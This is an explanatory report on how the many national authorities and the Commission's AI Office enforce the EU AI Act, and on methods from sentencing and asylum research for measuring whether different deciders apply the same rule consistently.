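# Consistency of enforcement when many regulators police the same AI rules

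## Who enforces the same AI rules, and where can their decisions diverge?

Enforcement of a rule is consistent when the outcome of a case does not depend on which authority or official decides it. The issue is old in criminal sentencing, tax and banking supervision, where many officials separately apply the same rule. It now arises for artificial intelligence because governments have divided the enforcement of AI laws among multiple authorities. The largest example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its text is the same in all 27 member states, but each state's own authorities apply most of it.

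A company might sell recruitment software to employers in Ireland, Germany, Italy, Hungary and Cyprus. The software reads CVs and ranks applicants, and an optional module scores their facial expressions in recorded interviews. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, classes CV-sorting software as high-risk, which makes it lawful under strict conditions, and lists emotion recognition in workplaces among nine banned practices. These rules would apply even if the company were based outside the Union, because Article 2 of the Act, in the amended text reprinted by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), also covers providers elsewhere who sell into it.

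Five different institutions could act against this product. Ireland has divided enforcement among fifteen bodies. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) lists among them the Workplace Relations Commission, which handles employment disputes and is the most likely to cover hiring software. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms, post and energy networks, has had the central role since the national implementing law took effect on 29 July 2026, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). For the other three countries, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, names Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, Hungary's Minister for Enterprise Development and Cyprus's Commissioner of Communications. Data protection authorities could also open cases about the applicants' personal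 data, and a rejected applicant could sue the employer for discrimination.

### How the AI Act divides the work

Market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcing. These national bodies check products already on the market, and EU product law relied on them for toys, lifts and radio equipment long before the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can monitor AI systems remotely, access documentation, data sets and source code, order corrections, and impose penalties. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. A country may appoint several of these authorities, but must then choose one as the single point of contact for the public and other governments.

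Notifying authorities work at an earlier stage. They designate independent testing organisations, called "notified bodies", to assess certain high-risk systems before sale, and do no testing themselves (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). Only some biometric systems and some regulated products, such as medical devices, need this outside assessment. The CV-ranking software does not, so its maker could sell it to employers based on its own paperwork, and a market surveillance authority would probably be the first outsider to examine it.

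Sector regulators take over in some fields. Financial supervisors check the AI that banks use, and separate bodies may check systems for law enforcement. Equality commissions, ombudsmen and other bodies that protect fundamental rights have a smaller role. They can obtain documents about a system from the market surveillance authority, but the AI Act gives them no power to fine.

At EU level, the Commission's AI Office has sole charge of general-purpose AI models, large models that can perform many tasks and that other companies build into their products. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it has begun by asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents,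 including how many there were and where they affected the EU.

The European AI Board has one representative from each member state, but it is advisory and cannot overturn a national decision. At its tenth meeting, on 18 November 2026, national representatives compared their experience of market surveillance and of the banned practices. The AI Act also has no lead authority, the single national regulator that handles a company's cross-border cases under EU data protection law (the GDPR). Courts can correct decisions. National courts review the national authorities, and the Court of Justice of the EU reviews the AI Office. A national court that is unsure what the Act means can ask the Court of Justice, whose answer binds every authority in the Union.

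### Seventy-two authorities or two thousand

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and most missed the date. When the Future of Life Institute last updated its table, on 17 June 2026, nine states had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Twelve had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had nothing definite. Germany's law has since brought the number of states with both authorities to at least ten.

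Official lists lag behind national law. The April 2026 version of the Commission's list of contact points covers eight countries, three of them still awaiting a final national decision, and leaves out Denmark and Finland, which already had laws in place. Designation can also be partial. Denmark counts as settled in the June table because of a 2025 law, but in August 2026, when the duty to label deepfakes took effect, the responsible ministry was still working out who would supervise the new transparency rules, because the bill had lapsed at the March election. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) quotes Johan Busse, chair of the Danish Data Ethics Council, as saying that citizens who find an unlabelled deepfake have no real way to complain. The most likely explanation for Denmark's conflicting status is that the 2025 law covers only some of the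 Act's duties.

Estimates of the total number of enforcers range from 72 to more than 2,200. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, counts 72 bodies in 30 countries (the EU states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Of these, 41 are market surveillance authorities, 30 are coordinating national authorities and 28 are notifying authorities, with some bodies holding several roles. The law firm CMS, in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, instead counts every product-safety authority on the Commission's EU-wide list, reasoning that an authority responsible for a product also becomes responsible for the AI inside it. The list includes the Hellenic Recycling Agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. CMS also counts 208 fundamental rights bodies, which brings its total above 2,200.

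The larger figure is best read as an upper bound. It draws on 38 product categories, and the laws for some of these, such as crystal glass, textile labels and tyre labels, are not among those the AI Act attaches to. It also includes the rights bodies, which cannot fine anyone under the Act. The smaller figure covers bodies with a dedicated AI role, of which Ireland alone has fifteen, and will grow as more governments legislate.

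Countries also differ in how widely they spread the work. Cabas Arráiz classes 67% of the 30 countries as federated, with powers spread over existing sector regulators, and about 27% as centralised around one main body. These labels are rough. The Netherlands is classed as centralised, but the draft Dutch law of April 2026 would divide enforcement among ten sectoral authorities. Cyprus is missing from the centralised group, although it is the Future of Life Institute's own example of a single-authority country. Even where one body dominates, as in Spain, sector regulators still handle some of the enforcement. Cullen International's *Only a few EU countries have designated competent authorities*, an April 2026 survey of 19 countries, also found that most of those that had made or proposed a choice favoured spreading enforcement across several authorities. It found telecoms regulators with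 enforcement powers in nine countries.

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of national plans as they stood a week before the 2025 deadline, described notifying authorities as centralised and market surveillance as fragmented. But some countries' later laws also split the notifying role, with four authorities each in Ireland and Finland and five in Slovenia.

### What the 2026 amendment moved to Brussels

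In July 2026 the EU changed this structure through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its recitals call on authorities to avoid "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement". The amendment entered into force on 27 July, and the AI Office's new competence began on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

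The AI Office now has exclusive charge of two groups of AI systems. The first is systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. The second is systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. Within the first group, national authorities remain responsible for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for certain systems from financial institutions, police and border authorities.

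For the recruitment software, the enforcer therefore depends on corporate structure. National authorities supervise the tool if a start-up builds it on a licensed model, but the AI Office supervises an identical tool sold by the model's developer. Employers using either tool stay under national supervision unless they belong to the provider's corporate group, so a single complaint about the developer's tool could lead two authorities to investigate two companies over the same software. A national authority that suspects a breach by a provider under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to investigate. The Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it refuses.

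The amendment also postponed the rules on high-risk systems. As of December 2026, the main duties and the most an authority can fine for breaching them are these:

| Duty | Applies from | Who enforces it | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans, including emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 | National authorities; AI Office for its own systems | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
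| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; Commission fines possible from 2 August 2026 | AI Office | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency, including notices on chatbots and deepfake labels | 2 August 2026, with a delay to 2 December 2026 for machine-readable marks on older systems | National authorities; AI Office for its own systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Ban on "nudification" tools and AI-made child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | National authorities; AI Office for its own systems | €35 million or 7% |
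| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | National authorities; AI Office for its own systems | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | National authorities; AI Office for systems within large platforms | €15 million or 3% |

The maximum fine in each case is the higher of the two amounts. For small and medium-sized companies it is the lower, except under the duties on general-purpose models, where the higher amount applies to providers of every size. The amendment extended that relief to somewhat larger "small mid-caps", though not for banned practices. Within these limits, member states write their own penalty rules and decide whether and how far their public bodies can be fined. The AI Office can fine a breach of any provision that applies to the systems it supervises at the 3% level, while national authorities can use that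 level only for listed provisions and depend on national law for the rest.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the developers of the most capable models, and the state attorney general enforces the law in each. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report, and Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028. None of these laws targets makers of recruitment software. Those companies would face ordinary discrimination law, which the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, state agencies and rejected applicants can all invoke, though they do so differently.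 In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases based on a practice's effects without proof of intent. A month later a federal judge in California let applicants over 40 proceed collectively with a case of this kind against the software company Workday. The federal government has also tried to displace, or pre-empt, state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill, and an executive order that December created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, Congress has not passed a law to override the three states' laws on model developers, and those laws still stand.

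The United Kingdom has no general AI statute either. A 2023 government white paper set out five principles, including safety, fairness and the chance to contest a decision, and left existing regulators to apply them under their own laws. The medicines regulator therefore deals with AI in medical devices, and the Financial Conduct Authority with AI in banks. Recruitment software has no regulator of its own. The data protection regulator can fine its maker up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for misusing applicants' data. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate discrimination but cannot impose fines, and a rejected applicant can go to an employment tribunal. All three would treat the issue as one of fairness, but each would apply a different legal test.

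### Different rules, different enforcement and several enforcers

These comparisons mix situations that need separate treatment. Illinois developers will need a yearly audit from 2028 under state law, while California law does not require one. That difference is in the rules, so it would remain even if the two states' attorneys general agreed on everything.

Enforcement is inconsistent when authorities apply the same rule differently. Suppose the Italian cybersecurity agency decided that the facial-expression module was banned emotion recognition, while the Irish commission allowed it as a measure of attentiveness. Both would be applying the same sentence of the AI Act to the same product, and the company's legal position would depend on which authority handled the case. The bans are uniform across the EU, but the penalty rules are partly national. A gap between an Italian and an Irish fine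 is therefore not enough to show that the two authorities judge differently, since their legislators may have given them different instructions.

In a third situation, several enforcers act on one firm, each under its own law. For example, the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, and its developer also has duties under the AI Act. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarised an analysis of this case by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface. Böswald regards the Digital Services Act as the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, and the AI Act as necessary for duties on the underlying model, and recommends that the two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments. Even if both authorities are right, the company can face duplicate demands or a double penalty. Under the 2026 amendment, authorities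 should take account of fines already imposed on the same provider for the same conduct, so that the total stays proportionate.

### Where discretion enters

Discretion is the freedom a rule leaves to the person applying it. For example, a speed limit of 50 km/h defines speeding exactly but leaves police officers considerable freedom over whom to stop. A guideline is a published method for using discretion, such as a starting fine for each type of offence and a list of reasons to raise or lower it. Guidelines can be binding or advisory. The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's bans are advisory. They give examples of what each ban does and does not cover, but an authority or court may interpret the law differently.

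Authorities have discretion at every stage of a case, starting with the choice of whom to inspect. They can act on a complaint or on their own initiative, and few have the staff to look at everything. The AI Office has about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to a New York Times report that Uuk cites. The Office has set up a complaints tool for the public, a channel for companies that build on other firms' models and a whistleblower tool (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A country that has not designated an authority has no body tasked with inspecting the systems that the Act leaves to national supervision, although the AI Office can still inspect the providers in its own charge there.

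An authority that opens a case must then classify the system, and for the recruitment software most of the outcome depends on this step. A provider may conclude that a tool for a listed high-risk use poses no significant risk, provided it documents its reasons, which national authorities can ask to see. Software that only converts CVs into a common format could qualify for this exemption, but software that ranks people could not, because the Act always treats the profiling of individuals in a listed use as high-risk. A tool that highlights "relevant" experience and leaves the ranking to the recruiter is harder to classify. So is the facial-expression module, because the ban covers emotions but not physical states such as fatigue, and a vendor can describe the same output as either. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum fine is €70 million if the system is classified as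 banned and €30 million if it is classified as high-risk.

To find a breach, a regulator must apply open-ended words to particular facts. Training data for a high-risk system must be "sufficiently representative". Under the new ban on nudification tools, much depends on whether a provider had "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Technical standards should eventually make such phrases more precise, but they are late. Legislators wanted the standards in place before the high-risk rules apply, partly because of the risk of "divergent interpretation and uneven application".

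An authority that finds a breach can ask for a correction, restrict sales, or order the provider to withdraw the system or recall it from customers. If national law allows, it can instead issue only a warning. The AI Office can also accept a company's commitments, make them binding and close the case without establishing a breach. Two authorities that agree on the facts could therefore treat the same company differently, with one accepting binding commitments and the other ordering a recall.

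Authorities next decide the fine, for which the Act sets only a maximum. They must weigh the gravity and duration of the breach, the company's size, its earlier fines and its cooperation, but the Act gives no starting amounts or weights for these factors. Officials in Nicosia and Rome could each consider every factor in good faith and fine the same company €200,000 and €20 million respectively.

A company can challenge a national authority's decision in that country's courts, which have their own procedures and their own habits of deferring to officials. It can challenge an AI Office fine in the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Appeals correct only part of the enforcement process. Companies contest large fines, and a judge then examines the reasoning behind them, but hardly anyone can contest an inspection that never took place. Differences in whom authorities choose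 to inspect may therefore persist for years without a court reviewing them.

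## What is inconsistent enforcement, and how can it be measured?

When the Irish authority decides a case about recruitment software, nobody normally sees what the Italian authority would have decided in the same case. Measuring inconsistency means estimating that missing decision. Lawyers, economists and psychologists have studied this problem mainly in judges, because courts decide many similar cases and often assign them at random. Their definitions also apply to regulators, where a "case" can be a complaint about an AI system and a "decision" can be whether the system breaks the law.

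### Inconsistency, indeterminacy and error

The law professor Joshua Fischman defined three quantities in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (2014). Inconsistency is the chance that two randomly chosen deciders would reach different outcomes in a randomly chosen case. Indeterminacy is the share of cases in which the law does not require a particular result. Error is the share of cases in which the decision conflicts with what the law requires. An indeterminate case cannot produce an error, because either outcome is lawful.

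For example, an authority that cleared software for scoring job applicants' happiness in interviews would probably be wrong, since the AI Act bans emotion recognition at work. But the law may support either classification of the tool that only highlights "relevant" experience on a CV. If so, two authorities that classified it differently would be inconsistent, but neither would be wrong.

Observers can in principle count inconsistency from decisions alone, but not indeterminacy or error, because lawyers disagree about how often the law settles a case. Some sceptics hold that it rarely does. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought it usually does, with some open cases at the margin, and Ronald Dworkin argued that every case has a right answer. Fischman designed a method that works without settling this dispute.

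Consistency is a poor measure of quality, as a hypothetical court shows. If two judges decide every case wrongly in the same way, their inconsistency is zero and their error rate is 100%. If a third judge joins them and decides every case correctly, two of the three possible pairs of judges disagree on every case. Inconsistency rises to 67%, while the average error rate falls to 67%. The same could happen if two authorities wrongly accepted a facial-expression module as a measure of attentiveness and a third correctly banned it.

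### What breach rates can show

Two regulators can find breaches at the same rate and still disagree about which systems are in breach. Suppose that the Italian and Irish authorities each examined the same hundred AI systems and each found a breach in fifty. They might have picked the same fifty and agreed on every system, or picked opposite halves and disagreed on every system. If each had picked fifty at random, they would have disagreed on about half the systems.

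But the rates do set limits, which Fischman derives from a two-by-two table. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the Italian authority would find a breach, *b* the share in which the Irish authority would, and *x* the unknown share in which both would.

| | Irish authority: breach | Irish authority: no breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian authority: breach | x | a − x | a |
| Italian authority: no breach | b − x | 1 − a − b + x | 1 − a |
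| Total | b | 1 − b | 1 |

The authorities disagree in the two cells where only one of them finds a breach. Together, these cells contain a share a + b − 2x of the cases, so disagreement falls as the overlap x grows. The overlap cannot exceed the smaller of a and b, so disagreement is at least |a − b|. Because no cell can be negative, x must also be at least zero and at least a + b − 1, so disagreement is at most the smaller of a + b and 2 − a − b.

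If the Italian authority finds a breach in 30% of cases and the Irish authority finds one in 50% of the same cases, they disagree on at least 20% and at most 80% of them. They disagree on 20% if the Irish authority finds a breach in every case where the Italian one does, and on 80% if they never find a breach in the same case. If their findings were unrelated, they would disagree on 50%.

Fischman checked the limits against two US Supreme Court justices, whose disagreements are on record because they sat on the same cases. In the 2000 to 2009 terms, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. Based on these rates alone, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases, and they actually disagreed in 41%. That is near the minimum, but the result comes from one pair of justices who deliberated together. Fischman expects disagreement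 to be closest to the minimum in a narrow area of law, where deciders differ mostly in how strict they are.

Fischman applied the same method to a large group of judges, using 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants that the New York Immigration Court decided in 2003. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge should have received a similar mix. Among judges with at least 50 cases, one granted 89% of claims and another 2%, with the rest spread fairly evenly in between. Fischman estimated that two randomly chosen judges would disagree in between 28.8% and 51.7% of cases.

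The lower figure is more useful. It may be slightly too high, because equally strict judges with small caseloads can have different grant rates by chance, but the gaps here are far too large for chance to explain. The upper figure adds almost nothing, because even when a large group splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, only about half of the possible pairs disagree. In a court of about thirty judges, that share cannot exceed roughly 52%.

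### How much error the disagreement implies

If a case has one right answer, two authorities that decide it differently cannot both be right, so the rate at which they disagree sets a minimum on their average error rate. In the example with breach rates of 30% and 50%, the authorities disagree in at least 20% of cases. If every case has a right answer, one of them is wrong in each of those cases, and their error rates must average at least 10%. This minimum falls by half a point for each percentage point of cases that the law leaves open, with no single right answer. It is 5% if 10% of cases are open, and it reaches zero only if at least 20% are.

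Fischman plots these combinations as an indeterminacy-error curve. Given the decision rates, the possible combinations are those on or above the curve. The curve gives only a minimum for error, because deciders can also agree on the wrong answer.

If every claim in the asylum data had one right answer, at least 20% of the decisions were wrong. If the law left 20% of the claims open, with no single right answer, at least 10% of the decisions were wrong. All the decisions could have been correct only if the law left at least 84% of the claims open. The minimum error rate is therefore higher if the law settled more of the claims. These errors include mistakes of fact, since much depended on whether a judge believed the applicant's account.

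### Level noise and pattern noise

Disagreements between authorities can cancel out in their overall breach rates. Suppose that the Italian and Irish authorities judge the same cases, half about hiring tools and half about credit scoring, and each finds a breach in 40% of them. Those rates are consistent with agreement on every case. But if the Italian authority finds a breach in 60% of the hiring cases and 20% of the credit cases, and the Irish authority does the reverse, they must disagree on at least 40% of the cases of each type.

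In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) separate two kinds of difference between deciders. Level noise is the difference in their average strictness, and pattern noise is the difference in how they react to particular cases, whatever their average strictness. Measuring noise suits amounts such as fines and prison terms. A yes-or-no comparison is too crude for these, because two authorities that both find a breach would count as agreeing even if one fined the company a hundred times as much as the other.

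Total noise is the standard deviation of the decisions that different deciders would make in the same case, averaged over cases as a root mean square. The formula is:

total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

A made-up example with two authorities and two cases shows the arithmetic:

| | Hiring tool | Credit-scoring tool | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian authority | €8 million | €4 million | €6 million |
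| Irish authority | €2 million | €6 million | €4 million |
| Average for the case | €5 million | €5 million | €5 million |

Each authority's average fine is €1 million from the overall average, so level noise is €1 million. If the authorities differed only in strictness, the Italian authority would have fined each company €6 million and the Irish authority €4 million. Each actual fine differs from the corresponding amount by €2 million, so pattern noise is €2 million. The fines are €3 million, €1 million, €3 million and €1 million from the averages for their cases. The mean of the squares of these distances is 5, which equals 1² + 2², so total noise is the square root of 5, or about €2.2 million. The squares add up because level noise accounts for each authority's average deviation, and the remaining deviations average to zero for each authority.

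A decider may also judge the same case differently on different days. Sibony and Sunstein, in their summary of *Noise*, attribute this "occasion noise" to factors such as tiredness, mood and haste. When each decider sees each case only once, researchers cannot separate occasion noise from lasting differences in outlook, so they count it as part of pattern noise.

### The 208 judges

The book illustrates the formula with *Sentence Decisionmaking* (1981) by Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, the first national survey of how US federal judges differ in sentencing. In the autumn of 1979, interviewers gave 16 hypothetical cases to each of 264 judges, 208 of whom are included in the published analysis. Each case was a bank robbery or a fraud. A card listed seven facts about it, including the offender's age and criminal record, the sum taken and whether the offender had pleaded guilty. Judges could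 choose any combination of prison, supervision and fine, and stated how long the offender should actually serve.

The average prison term was seven years. According to University of Chicago material on the book, the judges were unanimous about prison in only three of the sixteen cases. Clancy and colleagues attributed 45% of the variation in prison terms to differences between the cases, 21% to differences in the judges' average severity, and 34% to interactions. They describe the interactions as partly a matter of how facts combine within a case. But the figures in their table show that the 45% already includes all the differences among the sixteen cases' average sentences, so the whole 34% is pattern noise.

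Level noise is 2.7 years, pattern noise 3.4 years and total noise 4.3 years. Each value is the square root of a variance, calculated by dividing the article's sum of squares by the 3,328 sentences (208 judges times 16 cases). Kahneman and colleagues report lower values, about 2.4 years each for level and pattern noise and 3.4 years in total. They attribute 56% of the variation to the cases, compared with 45% in the article's table. The article's table is the better source because it is the original analysis. In both sets of figures, pattern noise is at least as large as level noise.

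Making lenient authorities stricter may remove only part of the inconsistency. If every judge in the study had kept their own view of each case but adopted the same average severity, total noise would have fallen only from 4.3 years to 3.4. The U.S. Sentencing Commission describes a similar result in an earlier study, from 1974, in which judges' differing treatment of particular crimes mattered more than the few judges who were severe or lenient throughout.

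Some of the pattern noise came from judges' differing views of how robbery compares with fraud, which accounted for nearly 12% of all variation in prison terms. Judges also disagreed about the purpose of the punishment. Clancy and colleagues asked each judge for the main goal of four of the sentences, and a majority of those who answered agreed on the goal in only four of the sixteen cases. In about half of the cases, judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets gave the longest terms and those who hoped for rehabilitation gave the shortest. Two AI authorities could likewise reach different decisions if one wants to deter other companies and the other wants to repair a particular product.

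Judges agreed even less about fines. Differences between the cases explained only 4% of the variation, compared with 38% for the judges' average severity and 58% for interactions between judge and case. Most of the interaction came from judges' differing reactions to the sum taken. These fines averaged $1,536 and were small additions to prison terms, so they are weak evidence about how regulators set a main penalty. But they show how little agreement there can be when officials must weigh the seriousness of harm under a law that gives no scale for turning it into money.

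The percentages also depend on the choice of cases. Clancy and colleagues used extremes, such as thefts of under $1,000 and over $100,000, or no criminal record and four convictions. More similar cases would have produced less variation between cases, so the judges' share would have been larger. The figures in years are therefore easier to interpret than the percentages, although they too come from an artificial set of cases.

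### Same-file studies

The survey of the 208 judges is a same-file study, in which researchers give several deciders the same case and compare their answers. Of the three main research designs, only this one shows disagreement directly. It measures level noise and pattern noise together, and researchers can also estimate occasion noise by presenting the same file again some weeks later.

The method is not very realistic. Judges who answer a questionnaire hear no argument from either side, write no reasons and affect no real person, as Fischman points out. Some may decline to take part if they suspect the results will support a reform they oppose. Clancy and colleagues replied that judges rarely rely on more than about five factors. They also compared the influence of four factors (criminal record, age, role in the crime and plea) with an analysis of real sentences. The order of importance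 was the same for bank robbery but not for fraud, because age counted for less in real fraud sentences. But this comparison concerns the average judge, so it cannot show that real judges disagree as much as those in the survey.

A same-file study could send all EU market surveillance authorities the same dossier on a CV-ranking tool and compare their classifications and proposed fines. Because the researchers supply the facts, the study would miss differences that arise when one authority requests the source code and another accepts the company's own summary. Fischman considers sentencing councils, in which several judges independently recommend a sentence for a real offender before discussing it, more credible than surveys.

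### Random assignment of cases

Some courts assign cases at random. Over many cases, each judge then receives about the same mix, so a lasting gap between two judges' decision rates must come from the judges. Researchers can study these real decisions using only court records. But each case has only one decision, so researchers can measure differences in strictness and detect little of the pattern noise. If two judges have equal approval rates, the data are consistent with their agreeing on every case, even if they would often disagree.

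*Judicial Errors* (Norris, 2017) uses cases that two judges see in turn to compare how well judges recognise strong cases. In Canada, a person whose refugee claim the government has rejected can ask the Federal Court to review the decision. One judge decides whether the claimant has an arguable case, and if so, a different judge usually holds the full hearing. If two first-stage judges approve the same share of claimants, but a larger share of one judge's approved claimants win at the hearing, that judge is better at recognising strong cases.

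Norris estimated that two judges who approve the same share of claimants disagree on 13% of all claimants. An equally strict colleague would refuse 58% of the claimants whom the average judge approves. The second percentage is much higher because approvals are rare. Together, the figures imply that judges approve only about 11% of claimants. If judges approved 11% at random, they would disagree on about 20% of claimants, so the real judges agreed somewhat more often than they would by chance.

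These results rely on a stronger assumption than Fischman's limits do. Norris assumes that every claim has a single underlying strength, which all judges try to assess but none sees perfectly. If judges differ over what makes a claim strong, the second judge is a less reliable check on the first. Norris found suggestive evidence that judges disagree mostly because they misread individual cases, rather than because they hold different legal views. The estimates also agreed with refugee lawyers' opinions of the judges in a separate survey.

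### Rotation of supervisors

Some regulators take turns inspecting the same firm for years, as US federal and state supervisors do with many state-chartered banks. Researchers can then compare the ratings that each agency gives the same firm, so differences between the agencies' caseloads cannot explain a gap. The comparison requires a fixed schedule, because if the stricter agency steps in whenever a firm is in trouble, its low ratings will partly reflect that trouble.

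Rotation measures level noise well, because the average gap between two agencies across many firms shows which is stricter. It can also reveal a form of pattern noise, where the gap is wider for some kinds of firm. It is less informative about any one firm, which may have changed between visits. The agencies also influence each other's results. An inspector who has read a colleague's report may repeat its conclusions, which makes the agencies look more alike than they are. If a strict inspector forces a firm to fix a problem before the next agency arrives, that agency will seem too lenient.

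### Why totals of fines are not a measure of inconsistency

The AI Act provides neither random assignment nor regular rotation. The easiest figures to find will be national totals and averages of fines, and these can differ greatly even among authorities that would decide every case identically. If every authority fined companies 1% of turnover for the same breach, an authority with a single case, against a company with a turnover of €50 billion, would collect €500 million. An authority with ten cases, against companies with a turnover of €5 million each, would collect €500,000 in total. The first authority's average fine would be 10,000 times the second's.

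Expressing fines as a share of turnover would remove this effect of company size, but not differences in the seriousness of the breaches, which also depend on where cases arise. Cases reach an authority because a company sells there or because somebody there has complained. A country with many large employers will see more hiring software than one with a large tourist industry, and a country with active consumer groups may receive better-documented complaints. Equal totals don't show that enforcement is consistent either, because after similar breaches one authority could collect €10 million from a single company and another could collect it from fifty.

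Cases that authorities never open are a bigger problem, since they leave no public decision to compare. For example, suppose two countries each have 100 similar AI systems. One authority investigates 80 of them and finds 40 breaches, while the other investigates 10 and finds 5. Both report a breach rate of 50%, but a company's chance of being found in breach is 40% in the first country and 5% in the second. Fischman's method therefore requires that who decides a case does not affect whether it enters the data. A study of published judgments can fail this requirement if some judges publish more often than others.

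In the asylum data, applicants whose case went to a strict judge were more likely to abandon or withdraw it. Many studies leave such cases out, which makes strict judges look more generous than they are, so Fischman counted them as refusals. Companies can react in the same way. A provider that receives a letter from a strict authority may switch off its facial-expression module at once, and the authority may close the case without a fine. An authority that companies fear could therefore report lower fines than a lenient one whose warnings they ignore. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need each authority's full record of complaints and inspections, including the cases it closed without a decision.

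## How far apart are judges, and do guidelines bring them closer?

The AI Act is too new to have produced such records, but US federal courts have kept them for decades. Judges in those courts sentenced almost as they saw fit until 1987, had to follow guidelines from 1987 to 2005, and since then have had guidelines that are only advisory. Researchers have measured sentencing disparity, the inconsistency between judges' sentences, before and after each change.

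### Fifty judges and the same files

Before 1987, Congress set a maximum penalty for each crime, and a judge could choose any sentence up to it. An unarmed bank robber could get anything from probation to 20 years in prison. Judges did not have to say which facts they had relied on, and appeal courts could not normally review the length of a lawful sentence. Marvin Frankel, a federal judge in New York, called these powers "terrifying and intolerable" in *Criminal Sentences* (1973). Frankel's evidence was mostly anecdotal. For example, some judges gave the maximum sentence to men who had refused the military draft on principle, while others gave them almost no prison time, according to Anderson, Kling and Stith's *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999).

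Frankel then helped to organise a study that gave the same files to judges in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) reported the results. Fifty judges took part, including all 43 in full service. Over six weeks, each received up to thirty presentence reports, in which probation officers describe the crime and the offender. Twenty were real reports with the names and dates altered. Each of the twenty covered a different type of crime, and the organisers avoided unusual cases. The judges returned 1,442 sentences, roughly as many as they would normally hand down in half a year.

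The widest gap came in an extortion case, where the harshest judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine and the most lenient chose three years and no fine. Of the 45 judges whose sentences in that case the researchers could rank, twelve gave at least 15 years and another twelve gave eight years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison. An offender who had transported stolen securities would have received three years in prison from one judge and a year's probation from another. Without the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each case, the judges still disagreed about prison in twelve cases.

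As in the later survey of 208 judges, most of the disagreement was pattern noise. Judges within the same district differed far more than the districts did from one another. Experience did not bring judges closer either. Partridge and Eldridge found about the same spread among judges with more than five years on the federal bench, in the eight types of case those judges knew best.

No single issue explained the disagreement. In ten further cases, the researchers randomly split the judges into two groups and changed one fact in the case that each group saw. For instance, one group sentenced an offender who had pleaded guilty, and the other sentenced the same offender after a trial. Judges disagreed about how much some of these facts should matter, but this had no noticeable effect on the overall spread of sentences. A rule that settled only how to treat guilty pleas, or only how to treat drug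 addiction, would therefore have done little to reduce that spread.

Partridge and Eldridge accepted that the artificial setting may have exaggerated the disagreement a little. But giving judges identical files probably reduced it, because in practice different probation officers would describe similar offenders differently.

Parole is a more serious problem for the study. In 1974 most prisoners could leave long before their sentence ended, and the organisers did not say whether judges should allow for this. Two judges who announced 15 years and eight years may have expected the offender to serve a similar time. Anderson and colleagues cite a later reanalysis that attributed much of the apparent difference between judges to their assumptions about parole. In the extortion case, the minimum time before parole ranged from one year to six years and eight months. That gap is smaller in years,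 but the longest minimum is still almost seven times the shortest. Parole also could not remove the difference when one judge would have imprisoned an offender and another would have given the same offender probation.

### Asylum, where judges have no guideline

US asylum decisions avoid this complication because an immigration judge either grants asylum or refuses it. Among the New York judges Fischman studied, individual grant rates for Chinese claims ranged from 2% to 89%. The law professors Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found similar extremes in *Refugee Roulette* (2007). In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%.

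These judges all apply the same legal test, whether the applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution on certain grounds, and applicants who lose can appeal. But no guideline connects particular facts to a result, and a common statute and a right of appeal were not enough to make the decisions consistent. Companies under the AI Act have the same two protections, although their appeals go to 27 different court systems.

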